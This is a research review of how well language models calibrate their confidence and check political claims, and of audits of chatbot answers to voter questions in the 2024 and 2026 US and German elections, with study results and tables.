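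The method Srey and colleagues developed ranked a true claim above a false one 78% of the time in English, 58% in Hindi and 60% in Thai. None of the nine other methods they tried did better than 64% in Hindi or Thai. Yet their method's calibration error was lower in Hindi (0.06) than in English (0.16). They explain that it gave most Hindi claims a confidence near the middle of the scale, which suits a set in which about half of the claims are true.

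Some of the missing information may already be in the model. The team trained a small model to give Hindi claims the same evidence scores it gave their English translations, without using labels for which claims were true. Its chance of ranking a true Hindi claim above a false one rose from 57% to 71%, compared with 88% in English.

### Confidence about local facts

*MSQA* (2026) tests models on questions about local culture, written in the languages concerned. Such questions can show how confident a model is when it doesn't know a fact, which translated exam questions do not. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. GPT-5.2 did relatively well, but its confidence and accuracy still differed by 34 points on average. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports that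 models are worse calibrated on facts specific to a language's culture than on general facts.

County rules and minor offices are local facts too, so these results are a reason to distrust a chatbot's stated 95% confidence in a correction deadline. The local questions may be harder, however, so the results do not show that local subjects themselves cause overconfidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), overconfidence grew within a single subject as the task required more precise answers.

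### Confidence when models code political texts

Most calibration research on political material comes from social scientists who use models to label texts and often keep only the labels in which the model is most confident. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) show how this can backfire in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*. They had GPT-5-nano score sentences from the minutes of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee on whether they favored tighter or looser monetary policy, then measured how strongly the scores followed changes in consumer prices.

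The slope was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of the model's labels, and 0.026 with only the model's labels above 90% confidence. Filtering by confidence, which was meant to remove errors, moved the estimate further from the human-label result. This is one example from 37 sets of minutes, and filtering might do less harm elsewhere.

The team also tested eight models on 14 qualities of text, including politeness, hate speech and how typical a text is of Democrats or Republicans. An answer counted as right if it fell within a set distance of the human score. The average calibration error of stated confidence ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. GPT-5-mini agreed best with the human ranking of texts, but its calibration error was 0.47, so a model can label texts well even when its stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

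Rescaling brought most of these errors below 0.05, but it also clustered the confidence values near the model's average accuracy. This clustering may be appropriate, because if raw confidence barely separates correct labels from incorrect ones, a realistic estimate will be nearly the same for all of them. Wang and colleagues, however, treat it as a fault of the rescaling.

Training a smaller classifier on the model's labels may work better. Wang and colleagues reduced the average error from 0.40 to 0.23 this way. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes a similar approach to estimating Florida voters' race or ethnicity from their names. The error was 0.16 for GPT-4o's token probabilities and 0.03 for a simple classifier trained on a language model's labels.

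Labeling a text depends more on reading skill than on political knowledge. Denney and DiGiuseppe repeated seven published political science studies with newer models, and one of those studies comes closer to asking an ordinary political question. The model sees only a country's name and must give its 2023 score on each of 53 indicators of democracy, such as those in the V-Dem database, which draws on ratings by country experts. The test covered 171 countries and three systems. One system, JEV, returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text.

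| System | Exact match with V-Dem | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 54% | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 0.39 | 0.61 |

The three were about equally accurate, but Luna's average confidence was 91%. About nine in ten of its scores were within one step of V-Dem's, so most of its misses were small. Luna is a low-cost model and ran with reasoning turned off, so a chatbot that reasons first might do better or worse.

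Luna was also less well calibrated than JEV on all eight tasks that involved reading a text and had clear human labels. On the task that compared pairs of survey answers, the difference disappeared when the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so some of Luna's confidence evidently depended on which answer came first.

A model's stated confidence can be informative about its accuracy. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two older models to guess from online posts whether the writer was a Republican or a Democrat, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. On a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, GPT-4o scored about 0.5 at its lowest confidence and above 0.8 at its highest. This is evidence that the ratings usefully rank guesses in English, but not that they are calibrated, because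 a rating of 4 does not correspond to any particular chance of being right.

### The missing comparison between political topics

No published study appears to compare a model's calibration across political topics, such as national offices, official statistics and local voting rules. The studies above compare calibration across languages, models or labeling tasks. Denney and DiGiuseppe report calibration for each task, but the tasks differ in format and difficulty as well as subject.

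The closest test on political topics is *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026), which gave three models documents about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then removed the relevant passage, made it vague or added one that contradicted it. AI judges checked whether the answers were faithful to the documents, impartial and suitably certain. In the German test, the average score for all three qualities was 97% with clear documents and 80% with contradictory ones. These scores measure whether a model's wording fits the documents it was given, not how often the model is right when it sounds sure, because a confident answer from memory may be true even if the documents don't support it.

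A proper comparison would need many questions on each topic, with dated official answers. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to 100 answers about county rules, and 73 turn out to be right. The shortfall could easily be due to chance, which can move the count by about eight in either direction. With 400 such answers, the margin shrinks to about four percentage points.

The researcher would also have to account for difficulty, because questions about county rules are probably harder than questions about presidents. Grimbly recommends reporting the raw gap alongside one adjusted for difficulty, and the same would make sense for topics. The test should report ranking as well as calibration error, and include the percentages and wording that users see. It should also run with web search on and off, since a model may be confident because it found either an official page or an outdated one.

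Some of the data needed for these tests already exists. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) uses the official positions of every party that took part in Germany's voting-advice tool at the last four federal elections. Adding a confidence measure would show whether models are more overconfident about tiny parties than about large ones. Denney and DiGiuseppe have also archived every response from GPT-6 Luna, so a researcher could compare its calibration on heavily and thinly documented countries without querying the model again. However, experts may disagree more about some countries than others, which could be mistaken for overconfidence.

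## Tests of models as checkers of political claims

Professional fact-checkers have published verdicts on tens of thousands of political claims, and researchers can use these verdicts as an answer key. In the usual test, researchers give a model a claim and its source, then check whether the model's verdict matches the fact-checkers'. A model can score well by weighing the evidence or by finding or remembering the published verdict, but only the ability to weigh evidence helps with a claim that nobody has checked.

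### Six labels and how to score them

PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organization, rates claims as True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire, its label for false claims that are also ridiculous. One fact may be enough to separate a true claim from a false one, but choosing between Mostly True and Half True means judging how much missing context matters, and careful people can disagree about that. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which an OpenAI model matched nearly 70% of PolitiFact's verdicts when the only options were true and false. On the full scale, its best result was 47%, for Mostly True verdicts, and it matched only 10% of the True ones.

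With six labels, researchers often report macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the model found. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

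Suppose fact-checkers rated eight claims False and two True, and a model labels all ten False. Its accuracy is 80%. For the label False, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. For True, its F1 is zero because it identified neither of the true claims. The macro F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is therefore 0.44, which reflects the model's failure on true claims better than its accuracy does.

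The measure counts all wrong labels equally, whether a model rates a Mostly True claim as True or as Pants on Fire. A low score on six labels therefore does not mean that a model confuses truth with falsehood.

### Fifteen models and 6,137 claims

DeVerna's team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024. A model could also answer "not enough information", which counted as a missed label. The table shows macro F1 for some of the models, first unaided and then with six summaries of PolitiFact articles added to the question.

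| Model | Unaided | With summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o Search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Standard models that answered from stored knowledge had macro F1 scores of 0.14 to 0.32 and accuracy of 20% to 32%. A program that always answered False would have had an accuracy of 31% but a macro F1 of only 0.08. The models' stored knowledge therefore helped, but not enough to place claims reliably on PolitiFact's scale.

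Reasoning before answering helped a little in most cases but lowered the score of one Gemini model. The team calls the gains from web search moderate, but search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score and slightly lowered the scores of both Gemini models. The Gemini models almost never cited a web page when they had search, which suggests that they made little use of it.

To supply the summaries, the team built a curated retrieval system, which searches a chosen collection of documents instead of the open web. GPT-3.5 summarized about 24,000 PolitiFact articles, and a program then found the summaries closest in meaning to each claim. The right summary was among the top six for 98% of claims. The summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233% across all the models.

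### Sources the search models cited

GPT-4o Search gave at least one link in 64% of its unaided answers and linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46%. Besides PolitiFact, the two GPT search models often cited FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press, CNN and US government pages. Of the cited sources with a NewsGuard rating, nearly 99% were rated generally credible, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*.

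The sources also leaned left, even without PolitiFact. DeVerna and colleagues scored each site by who had shared links to it on Twitter between 2011 and 2022, on a scale from −1 (only Democrats) to +1 (only Republicans). The citations clustered around −0.3, which is PolitiFact's score.

This measure describes a site's audience, so it does not show that the site's reporting or the models' verdicts were slanted. The lean could come from the models, from the search engines behind them, or from the politics of people who share fact-checks. A conservative reader might still trust a verdict less if it is supported mainly by such sources.

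### Copying a verdict or reaching one

Every curated summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A model given the right summary could copy the label, so the score of 0.90 partly measures whether the system found that summary. The web search results have a similar problem, since PolitiFact's article also states its verdict.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited by access to the right information, not by how they reason over it. The experiment is good evidence that access matters, but it is a weak test of reasoning because copying a label requires so little reasoning. A harder version would remove the article on the claim and leave only related articles and primary sources.

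Relaying an existing verdict is still useful because politicians repeat claims, and a reader who asks about an old one mainly needs the system to find the fact-check. But some models can't do even this reliably. Llama 3.2 3B gave PolitiFact's label for only 41% of claims when it was given six summaries. Models were also told to abstain if none of the summaries was relevant, but they often gave a verdict anyway.

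In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to measure how much models gain from information that did not exist when someone made the claim. They used AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with web pages as evidence, and excluded pages from fact-checking sites. Accuracy on a true-or-false test rose from 78.2% with only pages published by the date of the claim to 84.4% with later pages included. They attribute about half of the gain to hindsight and the rest to having more evidence. In a second collection, which contained few later pages, the difference was negligible.

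Lu and Setiawan also tested what a model had memorized. Without any evidence, Qwen3-14B judged 71% of claims correctly, barely more than the 68% it would have scored by calling them all false. When they replaced names with placeholders, accuracy fell by only three points, but the share of true claims that the model identified as true fell from 42% to 13%. They take this as a sign that the model had memorized how events turned out. In a model too old to have memorized the outcomes, the change went the other way, which supports their view. However, some claims cannot be checked without names. One concerned a Russian COVID-19 vaccine, and no reader could judge it without knowing the country or the disease. Replacing names therefore prevents the model from using ordinary knowledge as well as memorized outcomes, and the drop reflects both.

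### When fact-checkers disagree

A model can also disagree with a fact-checker and be right. Lu and Setiawan cite the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook treated it as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, then allowed them again in May 2021. A model that called the question open would have lost points under an answer key written in 2020.

Tests that use several fact-checkers show how often they disagree. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports that users of X made about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to two AI systems, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. The researchers hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 posts that both systems had answered as true, false or uncertain. Grok agreed with them about 54% of the time according to *Asking Grok* (2026), and 57.9% according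 to *Fact-check?* (2026). The professionals agreed with one another only 64% of the time. Grok fell short of that by about 6 to 10 percentage points, much less than its shortfall from 100%.

AI systems can agree with each other more often than they agree with people. In *Fact-check?*, Perplexity confirmed 84% of the posts that Grok had rated true and 80% of those it had rated false, excluding posts that Perplexity could not resolve. These figures also leave out Grok's mixed verdicts, which makes the comparison easier than the one with the professionals. Two systems trained on similar text and searching the same web can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

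### Results with newer models

The models in DeVerna's test date from 2024 and early 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably score higher unaided. The nearest newer result comes from *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), whose researchers had GPT-5.4 rate how misleading 2,159 PolitiFact claims were, from 0 to 1. The average rose in the right order:

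| PolitiFact's verdict | Claims | Average rating by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| True | 67 | 0.37 |
| Mostly true | 134 | 0.55 |
| Mostly false | 200 | 0.77 |
| False | 1,758 | 0.90 |

The model clearly separated true claims from false ones on average, but it rated the typical mostly true claim as more misleading than not. The study included few true claims, so the averages for them are less certain. A smaller GPT model in the same study rated true claims as even more misleading, with an average score of 0.66.

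Better models still depend on good evidence. *CAAFC* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, with retrieved evidence, correctly judged 91% of 196 claims that appeared after its release, about the same as its result on older claims. But *The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that when researchers gave models fabricated evidence, accuracy in the hardest condition fell by 44% to 83% of its original level, depending on the model. Models including GPT-5 recognized false claims at first, then accepted them after seeing the fabricated evidence.

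Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, found a similarly large drop in accuracy in a small model. Llama 3.1 8B judged 80% of 190 English claims correctly with sound evidence and 17% after Shah edited the evidence to mislead. Across English, German, Greek and Romanian, the losses were larger in languages with fewer resources. Translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English removed much of the difference.

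### Claims in 30 languages

Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. The models answered "true", "false" or "no verdict" from stored knowledge. GPT-4o had the highest published accuracy, at 73%. The published accuracy figures cover only the claims on which a model gave a verdict, but the table shows shares of all the claims, calculated from the published figures.

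| Model | Right | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58% | 25% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 32% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 34% | 26% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 34% | 29% | 37% |

GPT-4o gave the fewest wrong verdicts, but it gave no verdict on more than 40% of the claims. For a reader who can check the claims elsewhere, that is probably better than GPT-3.5's record.

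All five models did worse on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions. GPT-3.5, for example, was wrong on 41% of the factual claims and 21% of the opinions. Saju and colleagues suggest that models judge opinions by tone and plausibility but need specific knowledge to judge factual claims.

The distinction between fact and opinion is looser than the title suggests, because GPT-3.5 sorted the claims by their wording. The claims it classified as opinion include a German one that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and must have come from a laboratory, which all five models correctly called false. Those it classified as fact include a Serbian one that the country's agricultural exports had risen by 40% in early 2011, which is true, though only Mixtral called it true. The first is a famous rumor and the second an obscure statistic, so part of the difference may come from how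 well known the claims are. GPT-3.5 also made more errors on the economy and environment (37%) than on health and pandemics (22%), which fits this explanation.

GPT-3.5's error rate was highest in Serbian (50%), Arabic (46%) and Polish (42%), and lowest in Dutch (13%) and German (17%). The claims differed between languages, so these figures do not isolate the effect of language. If fact-checkers in one country mostly debunk viral rumors and those in another check politicians' statistics, the second country's language will look harder. After a statistical adjustment for several features of the claims, GPT-3.5 was still more likely to be wrong in Arabic, Italian and Polish than in English. None of these is a small language, so the amount of text online cannot be the whole explanation.

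*Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by giving eight models the same 1,500 claims in eight languages. Every model judged the claims better in English, by an average of 0.046 in AUROC. The gap was largest for a small Llama model, which scored 0.86 in English and 0.52, close to guessing, in Arabic.

A simple classifier that read the Llama model's internal activations could separate true from false Arabic claims with an AUROC of 0.87. The activations therefore contained much of the information, but the model's answers did not reflect it. Ahmad and colleagues adjusted the activations to align with those for English, without retraining the model, and its Arabic score rose to 0.84. Across all eight models, the adjustment closed 75% of the gap. The adjustment can work only where the model has already learned something about the claim, so it would not supply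 a missing fact about local politics.

### Small models and misplaced confidence

In *Scaling Truth*, Qazi, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims that 174 fact-checking organizations had assessed in 47 languages. Smaller models were highly confident, more so than larger models, even though they were less accurate. The researchers call this a confidence paradox. The gaps in performance were widest for languages other than English and for claims from the Global South.

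A user who chose a model by how confident its answers sound would therefore tend to pick a worse one. The comparison is between models, so it does not show whether a given model is more confident when it is right.

The paradox matters most to organizations with little money, which usually run small models because they are cheaper. A fact-checking group in a poor country may get high confidence and low accuracy on the claims where it has the least help from others. Saju's results only partly fit this pattern. Llama 3.1 8B gave a verdict far more often than GPT-4o and was less accurate when it did, but the larger Llama model was less accurate than the small one even though it abstained more often.

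### Claims that nobody has checked

When a claim has been widely fact-checked, a model's training text may contain the verdict many times, and a search can find the fact-check. This may help explain why the chatbots in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit refuted false election claims at high rates. When a candidate in a county race says that the clerk threw out 300 valid ballots, there may be no fact-check in the training text or online. The model then has to rely on a few local pages or on how plausible the claim sounds. Wrong AI fact-checks can make readers worse at judging headlines.

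Tests seem to conflict on whether models are less accurate on new claims. When GPT-4o gave a verdict in Saju's test, it was right on 80% of claims made after its training data ended and 73% of earlier ones. In *Global-Liar* (Mirza, Coelho and colleagues, 2024), an early test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, accuracy was markedly lower on claims made after the models' training data ended.

The choice of claims could explain the difference. *Global-Liar* has 600 statements, half of them true, and the true ones come from newspapers. A model cannot verify an unremarkable news report from last month. Saju's claims are those that fact-checkers chose to publish, and if recent ones are more often false, a model that tends to label claims false can score well without any information about the events. GPT-4o also abstained often. In a follow-up with claims about events after its training, it gave a verdict on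 only 917 of 1,970.

Some recent claims also depend on old facts that models could already have learned. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) describes a recently checked claim that depended on a US law from 1986. Stored knowledge is much less useful when the facts have changed. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered only 24 of 103 questions about such facts without search.

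Search helps a model check a claim only after someone has published reliable information about it. During the 2026 war in the Middle East, X users asked Grok whether wartime images and posts were genuine. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok sometimes failed to identify manipulated material, and in other cases answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers.

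Countries with few fact-checkers have this problem all the time. *Global-Liar* has 100 statements from each of six world regions, and the models were much less accurate on statements from Africa and the Middle East. Fact-checks are also concentrated in a few places. In the collection that Quelle and Bovet used for *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models* (2024), eight websites published 73% of the fact-checks, and 266 published only one each. Saju and colleagues left out every language with fewer than 100 claims, so their test probably misses the places where models have the least information to use.

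A fact-check from another country can help, but finding it may require searching across languages. *AfrIFact* (2026), which covers ten African languages and English, reports that even the best tools for matching texts by meaning did not do this well. Models were also unreliable at judging claims in the African languages, although adding a few worked examples to the question improved one model's performance by up to 43%.

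A curated collection of fact-checks would be a better remedy, but someone has to write them first. Even well-funded fact-checkers have to choose among hundreds of thousands of false claims a day, according to *Fact-checking what matters* (2026). *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) warns that fact-checking is often done within partisan or state-aligned institutions. If a government runs the only fact-checking site in a language, a system that copies the site's verdicts will repeat the government's position, and a test that uses those verdicts as its answer key will score the system as accurate.

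## Audits of chatbots on election questions

Many voters ask chatbots for practical information, such as when to mail a ballot or what identification to bring, rather than to check a claim. Researchers test the answers through audits, in which they put a set list of questions to a deployed system and grade its answers against a reference. Error rates published since 2024 range from zero to about half. Models have improved over that time, but much of the range comes from differences in what researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

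### Twenty questions about each of ten states

In the best-documented audit of 2026, de la Fuente and colleagues found six chatbots giving Pennsylvania's old rule on undated ballots. The team collected the answers in mid-June and published the results on September 3. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, such as whether someone else may return a voter's ballot, and five leading questions about disputed claims. Seven of the 15 ordinary questions covered the same topics in every state, and the other eight concerned the state's own procedures. Each model answered every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search available, for a total of 2,400 answers.

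The states were Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Utah. The team chose them partly because they had recent rule changes, lawsuits and controversies, so the results come from states where a chatbot is more likely than usual to be out of date.

For each ordinary question, the researchers wrote a reference answer with the deadlines, exceptions and pending changes a voter would need. A language model flagged possible problems in each response, and seven analysts then assigned a grade.

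| Grade | Meaning | Share of English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Current, correct and complete for the question | 71% |
| Incomplete | The core answer is right, but a voter who follows it could still miss a deadline or lose her vote | 16% |
| Outdated | Presents an earlier election's dates or a superseded rule as current | 6% |
| Inaccurate | Contradicts the reference, treats a conditional outcome as automatic, or invents something such as a deadline | 6% |

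De la Fuente's team describes the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, as the ones that could meaningfully mislead a voter. That figure seems too low, because by the team's own definition an incomplete answer can also cause someone to lose their vote. But some of the incomplete answers left out only details that were arguably useful, so the share that put a vote at risk is probably between 12% and 29%.

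The next table shows the share of complete answers for each model. Some Spanish figures are approximate because the published results give only the size of the drop.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

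Each score is based on 150 answers, so chance alone can move it by about eight points in either direction. The order of the bottom four in English therefore means little, but the 18-point gap between Gemini and Grok is too large to attribute to chance. Muse Spark's results are also harder to compare with the others. Meta offers no suitable developer interface, so analysts typed the questions into its chatbot by hand, while a program sent them to the other five.

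Among those five, the average cost of producing an answer ranged from 1.7 cents for DeepSeek to 17.5 cents for GPT-5.5, and the more expensive answers tended to be more complete. The audit tested no paid versions, so it doesn't support the team's conclusion that voters who don't pay for a subscription are more likely to get poor guidance. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model, was the default for free users.

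### How a change in the law produces an outdated answer

All six models made an error on the Pennsylvania question that asked whether a voter would be told about a mistake on her mail ballot and could fix it. The question did not mention dates, but answering it requires explaining what counts as a mistake. In their explanations, the models cited the old rule on dates, which a federal court had ended about ten months earlier.

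Another question, which asked directly what happens if a Pennsylvania voter forgets the date, was not among the four with the most outdated or inaccurate answers. A search that names the date rule probably brings up news of the ruling. A search about ballot mistakes in general is more likely to bring up voter guides, some older than the ruling, that list the date among common errors. A model that copies such a list writes it in the present tense, so the voter can't tell that one item no longer applies.

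The team found a clearer example of the same pattern in Utah, where mail voters must write four digits of an identification number on the ballot. If a voter leaves them out in 2026, officials can still verify her by her signature. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check. The other five could easily have convinced a voter that a ballot without the digits would not count. An audit made up only of direct questions would miss this problem, and voters who have never heard of a rule can't ask about it directly.

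For Arizona, the team asked directly what happens if the signature on a mail ballot doesn't match and how long the voter has to fix it, but seven of the 12 answers were still outdated or inaccurate. Every model except Gemini gave the old deadline of five business days in at least one language, instead of the correct deadline of five calendar days.

Election Day in 2026 was Tuesday, November 3. The new deadline, five calendar days later, was Sunday, November 8, and the old one, five business days later, would have been Tuesday, November 10. A voter who relied on the old deadline and called the county on Monday would have been a day late. Because the new deadline is temporary, owners of pages that list the old one have little reason to take them down.

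Models made a similar error about Minnesota, often saying that the witness for an absentee ballot had to be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter. Since 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness.

De la Fuente and colleagues compare scores across models to guess at why the models made errors. No model scored above 70% on Arizona, and the best was 23 points ahead of the worst, which suggests that all of them had trouble finding current information. Scores ranged from 27% to 87% in North Carolina and from 30% to 83% in Ohio. Since some models did well in those states, the information must have been available, so the team attributes the failures to differences between the models. Each score comes from only about 30 answers, but gaps of more than 50 points are hard to explain by chance.

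Some errors were unrelated to changes in the law. DeepSeek gave dates from 2024 15 times and treated the current election cycle as 2025 in 36 answers. Muse Spark twice gave November 4 as the date of Election Day.

The team also describes a pattern of "false certainty", in which models gave definite answers when the rule was conditional or had recently changed. The researchers judged this from the wording of the answers and didn't measure the models' confidence, so the audit can't show whether the models sounded less sure when they were wrong.

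### Why Spanish answers were worse

In Spanish, 55% of the answers were complete, 16 percentage points fewer than in English. Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, but omissions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the drop in complete answers. On the simple question of whether a voter can vote by mail, 77% of English answers were complete, compared with 42% of Spanish answers. Spanish answers were at least as long as English ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Literal translation made some Spanish answers worse by blurring distinctions, such as the one between a polling place and a county election office.

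De la Fuente and colleagues argue that the models had the knowledge but failed to include it. The same model often stated the missing exception when asked in English, which gives this some support. But the same result could occur if a model searched when asked in English and not when asked in Spanish. On the leading questions, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers cited no source. Among ordinary answers, those without citations were far worse in both languages. If models search less often for Spanish questions, developers could close part of the gap by making them search.

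Having citations mattered much more for accuracy than their number or type. The two most accurate models in English were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources (867, 95% of them government pages), and Gemini, which cited the most (2,648, only 38% of them government pages).

Before publishing, analysts rechecked 300 responses to the questions on which a model's English and Spanish grades differed most. Any corrections would mostly have narrowed the gap, so inconsistent grading is unlikely to have created it.

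### Leading questions about fraud

The five leading questions for each state were about topics such as noncitizen voting, hacked machines and stuffed drop boxes. The models refuted the claim in the question in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones. They affirmed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked a 5% sample and judged the grades 92% to 100% accurate.

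The team notes that these rates may not apply to newer or more obscure claims, because journalists had been debunking most of the tested claims for years. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports a lower rate for false narratives from foreign propaganda, which chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the time on average.

A higher refutation rate is not always better, because some of the leading questions contained no false claim. One asked whether there had been any fraudulent mail ballots in Utah. Another was based on the illegal collection of ballots in a 2018 North Carolina congressional race, which led the state to order a new election. Five of the six models failed to refute a North Carolina question about ballot harvesting, critics' term for collecting other people's ballots. On questions like these, a hedged answer may be the accurate one,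 and a model that refutes everything may wrongly dismiss a real problem.

### Other audits before the midterms

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a much larger project by Innovating for the Public Good, a group Gardner founded. By late October, the project had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governor from seven systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI summaries in Google's search results. Researchers took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which reflect what people type into the search box. The questions covered likely winners, policies, candidates' backgrounds and controversies, and voting rules.

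In a sample of answers taken in October, 13.9% of those on voting procedures contained an outdated or inaccurate fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all subjects in the sample, 5.1% of answers had at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim.

Accuracy varied widely between systems. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers on voting were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. De la Fuente's team also found that ChatGPT's model performed much better than Claude's, although the two audits used different questions and probably different versions of the models.

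The most visible problem in Spanish was missing answers. On voting questions, 32% of responses were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. When Spanish answers cited an official source, the link led to a page in Spanish only 15% of the time. This may be partly because some election offices have no Spanish page to link to.

The project also included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten races. On those questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% to 4% of citations, and local news rose to 31%. Gardner mentions no matching set about Republicans, so these questions cannot show whether the systems treat both parties alike.

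An answer can also be wrong because a normally reliable source is wrong. Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers about 15 races included data from a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls. On October 20 the firm admitted that it had fabricated survey results. The New York Times and several other organizations that collect polls had already picked up its numbers, so checking only whether a source was reputable would not have screened them out.

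Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbots' answers, reported much worse results in May. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health care, foreign affairs and other news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

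The 90% figure is easy to misread because an answer with no factual error could fail for leaning toward one party or citing a foreign state-controlled outlet. At most 36% of the election answers had a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only on bias or sources. Yet Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, a newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, says in its headline that the tools are wrong 90% of the time.

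The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers on foreign policy. Citing China's *Global Times* for the Chinese government's position may be reasonable, but using it as evidence of what happened is a mistake. More worryingly for readers, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. If this result holds up, readers who judge answers by their polish will tend to trust the ones most likely to contain errors.

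Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides. The review found that leading chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. That figure is the top of a range, so the typical guide may have been considerably more accurate. A voter guide also covers much more than an answer to a single question, so a model has more chances to make a mistake.

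### Results from the 2024 elections

Before the 2024 US election, the AI Democracy Projects, run by the news outlet Proof News and a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had expert testers rate five models' answers to election questions. Their report, *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), found that a majority of testers judged about half of the answers inaccurate. They also rated more than a third incomplete, harmful or both, and 13% biased.

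Some of the errors were inventions, such as Meta's Llama 2 saying that Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows. Others resemble the errors of 2026. PBS reported that four of the five models said voter registration in Nevada would close weeks before Election Day, although the state had allowed registration on the day itself since 2019. The testers also faulted Claude for calling the allegations of fraud in Georgia in 2020 "a complex political issue" without saying that several official reviews had upheld the result. De la Fuente's team would probably have graded that answer as ambiguous.

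AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, tested models during the 2024 campaigns for German state parliaments. About 30% of GPT-3.5's answers were inaccurate, compared with about 14% of the newer GPT-4o's. Because AlgorithmWatch gave both models the same test, the difference is better evidence of progress than a comparison between separate audits.

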